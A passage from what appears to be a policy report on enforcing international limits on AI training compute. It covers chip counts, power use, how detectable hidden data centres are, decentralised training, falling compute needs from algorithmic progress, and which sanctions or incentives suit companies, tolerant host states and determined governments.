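An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training achieves only a share of that maximum, called "utilisation", because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

| H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 13 months | Nearly 11 years | Under 1 megawatt |
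| 10,000 | 29 days | Under 10 months | 10 megawatts |
| 32,500 | 9 days | 90 days | 33 megawatts |

The power figures assume a megawatt for every 1,000 H100s, as before. The 750 chips in the top row are the most a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without an American licence under the November 2026 rule. That limit effectively prevents a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented chips at one site. A customer willing to wait 13 months could still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

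The number of chips a training run needs depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. Apertus achieved about 21% utilisation, and at that speed a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take some 60,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's maximum speed, and on those assumptions 13,000 are enough. A regulator who converts a cap on FLOP into a limit on chips should plan for the lower number, since a government trying to evade the cap could hire engineers good enough to reach that efficiency.

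The cost of chips would not stop many governments. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 32,500 would cost roughly $1 billion. A 90-day run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 325 chips, costing about $10 million. To enforce such a low limit, MIRI's draft requires members to keep any group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored site. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

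### What outsiders could see

A secret run is easier to find if it uses a lot of electricity in one place. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search becomes quite difficult below 100. Large sites need substations, cooling equipment and heavy power lines. Burying the lines takes a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images. A government could hide the chips in an aluminium smelter, which already has the power supply. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might have to visit smelters too, but a state outside the treaty would not let them in.

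A secret uranium enrichment plant is harder to find than a large AI training run, because centrifuges use little electricity. But a government willing to train more slowly could make its run much less visible. With 10,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, and a cluster of that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably reveal.

It could also divide the chips among smaller sites. Splitting 32,500 H100s among 44 buildings would leave fewer than 750 in each, and each building's chips would draw less than a megawatt. The chips in a normal training run constantly exchange updates over fast connections, which is why developers put them close together. In newer methods, each site trains for longer on its own and sends the others much less data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100, and reports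 that start-ups have used decentralised methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

Those models are small. Even with the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus used, training a model with 10 billion parameters takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of 10²⁶. Nobody knows whether the methods will keep up with the largest models, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

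*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the number of chips allowed in them, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that linked sites produce. A memory limit works because each site normally has to hold the model it is training. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, can hold roughly 80 billion parameters.

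These are useful ways for a government to police companies on its own territory, but they are much less useful when the government itself is the offender, since it would ignore the limits and control the internet providers. Foreign intelligence agencies would then have to find the sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than hope to find secret data centres.

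### Why earlier successes may not carry over

Chips are harder to replace than almost anything offenders needed in the earlier cases. A hacker needs little more than a computer, and a scam boss can buy phones anywhere. Belfield reports that even the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A network like A. Q. Khan's would find it very hard to set up an alternative supply of advanced chips.

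But export controls on new chips don't remove the chips a state already has. Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date so quickly. This is true for a company that wants to lead the field, but much less so for a state that wants to exceed a fixed cap. An H100 that still works in 2030 will do as many operations per second as it did in 2022. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a state cut off from new supplies would eventually run short. But it could complete several training runs before then.

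The large number of existing chips is a concern. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If these 3.4 million chips are as fast as H100s on average, 1% of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. MIRI's draft treaty would give members 120 days to find and register their chips, but a state outside the treaty would have no such duty.

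Training is also much quicker than building a bomb, which has typically taken seven to 17 years. MIRI's draft gives a member accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are short enough for a 90-day run, but sanctions take far longer. The United States took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it, and sanctions disputes in the TIES dataset last 2.4 years on average.

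Enforcers would do better to act while the developer is still buying chips and building the data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares chip licensing to an employer withholding payroll tax before paying a worker, and compares fines to pursuing unpaid tax later.

A fine would come too late, because nobody can reliably take back a finished model. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it could ship out its centrifuges, and inspectors could count them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A state could surrender its entire data centre and keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Other governments would then be offering sanctions relief for stopping further training, while the state kept the model it had already trained.

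A state may not need to train a model from scratch. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone can download many of them. Nobody can recall those models, so the draft treaty limits further training on them to 10²³ FLOP. A state outside the treaty could ignore that limit too, using far fewer chips than training a similar model from scratch would take.

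### How fast the need for chips is falling

As algorithms improve, the number of chips that outsiders have to find keeps shrinking. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a study of what it costs to run open models. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost of a given score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.
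- It also quotes an older study of 231 language models, in which the training compute for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median reduction is about tenfold a year and the range is from 2 to 400. Its authors consider this method quite unreliable.

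The table applies each estimate to the 90-day run that takes 32,500 H100s today. It gives the time until a developer could train an equally good model in 90 days on 10,000 chips, a number near the limit of satellite detection, or on 750.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Until 10,000 H100s are enough | Until 750 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 12 months (7 to 33) | 3.2 years (2 to 8.7) |
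| 231 language models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 14 months (8 to 24) | 3.8 years (2 to 6.5) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 8 to 20 months | 2.1 to 5.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 6 months (2 to 20) | 1.6 years (0.6 to 5.4) |

The top row needs the most caution because it measures the cost of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. But even at the slowest estimated rate, enforcers have less than three years before satellites might miss such a run. At the more typical rates, they have about a year.

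A steady yearly rate is probably misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. The next big improvement could take years or arrive next month. Scher and colleagues worry about a sudden jump for this reason, and their draft treaty would ban research into better training methods. A state outside the treaty could continue that research and publish the results for everyone.

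*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that algorithmic progress has reduced compute needs much more for large training runs than for small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Anyone training on very little hardware may therefore benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below any limit a treaty would set, so this gives enforcers little reassurance about a hidden run on several thousand chips.

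Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. Inspectors can monitor declared chips and new production one chip at a time, so those checks depend less on how many chips a violation requires. If a treaty began soon, while a forbidden run still needed a large site, most chips could be registered before they became easy to hide.

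### Which measures suit which target

Every verdict below on a training run that breaks an agreed cap is an inference. Each one includes, in brackets, the case it is based on or a note that there is no close case.

| Measure | A company | A host that tolerates the run | A government that thinks its survival is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges and personal sanctions | May deter staff who travel or have assets abroad (hackers) | Weak alone, useful alongside other pressure (Prince Group) | Very unlikely to deter (Chinese and Russian officers) |
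| Trade and financial sanctions | Likely to deter if it needs foreign banks (Wegelin) | Likely to work if it depends on the senders (Switzerland) | Unlikely to work unless it needs their protection (North Korea, South Korea) |
| Withholding chips | Likely to delay, less so if it can rent or smuggle (China) | Likely to work if it wants a data-centre industry (no close case) | Likely to delay, but fails if it has enough chips (China) |
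| Barring the model from foreign markets | Likely to deter if it needs those customers (no close case) | Little effect (no close case) | Almost no effect (no close case) |
| Chips or sanctions relief in return for safeguards | May work if the offer is reliable (no close case) | Likely to work (money-laundering lists) | Possible if it trusts the offer and is less afraid of rivals (Iran in 2015) |
| Sabotage or force | Disrupts, but others may take over (ransomware gangs) | Risky and rarely necessary (no close case) | May delay the run or make the government more determined (Iraq, Iran) |

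The verdicts on tolerant hosts are the most certain in the table, because several governments have changed course under this kind of pressure and a data centre is hard to move. The verdict on withholding chips from a determined government is less certain. American controls have left Chinese developers about half a year behind, but those developers have still trained very large models. The same controls would set back a poorer country with no chip industry much more, provided they began before it had stockpiled chips.

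These measures would do little to deter the United States. American companies bought more than three-quarters of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, so they already have the chips. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and Taiwan could stop making Nvidia's processors, but both steps would take effect slowly, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. Other states would have to persuade the United States instead.

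A host government's interest in the project can also grow during a dispute. It might tolerate a company's data centre for the rent, then see what the model can do and decide it needs the model for its own security. Russian intelligence found uses for Evil Corp, and a strong AI model would be far more useful than a ransomware gang. Pressure on a host is therefore likely to work best before training finishes, while the government still sees the project as the company's concern.
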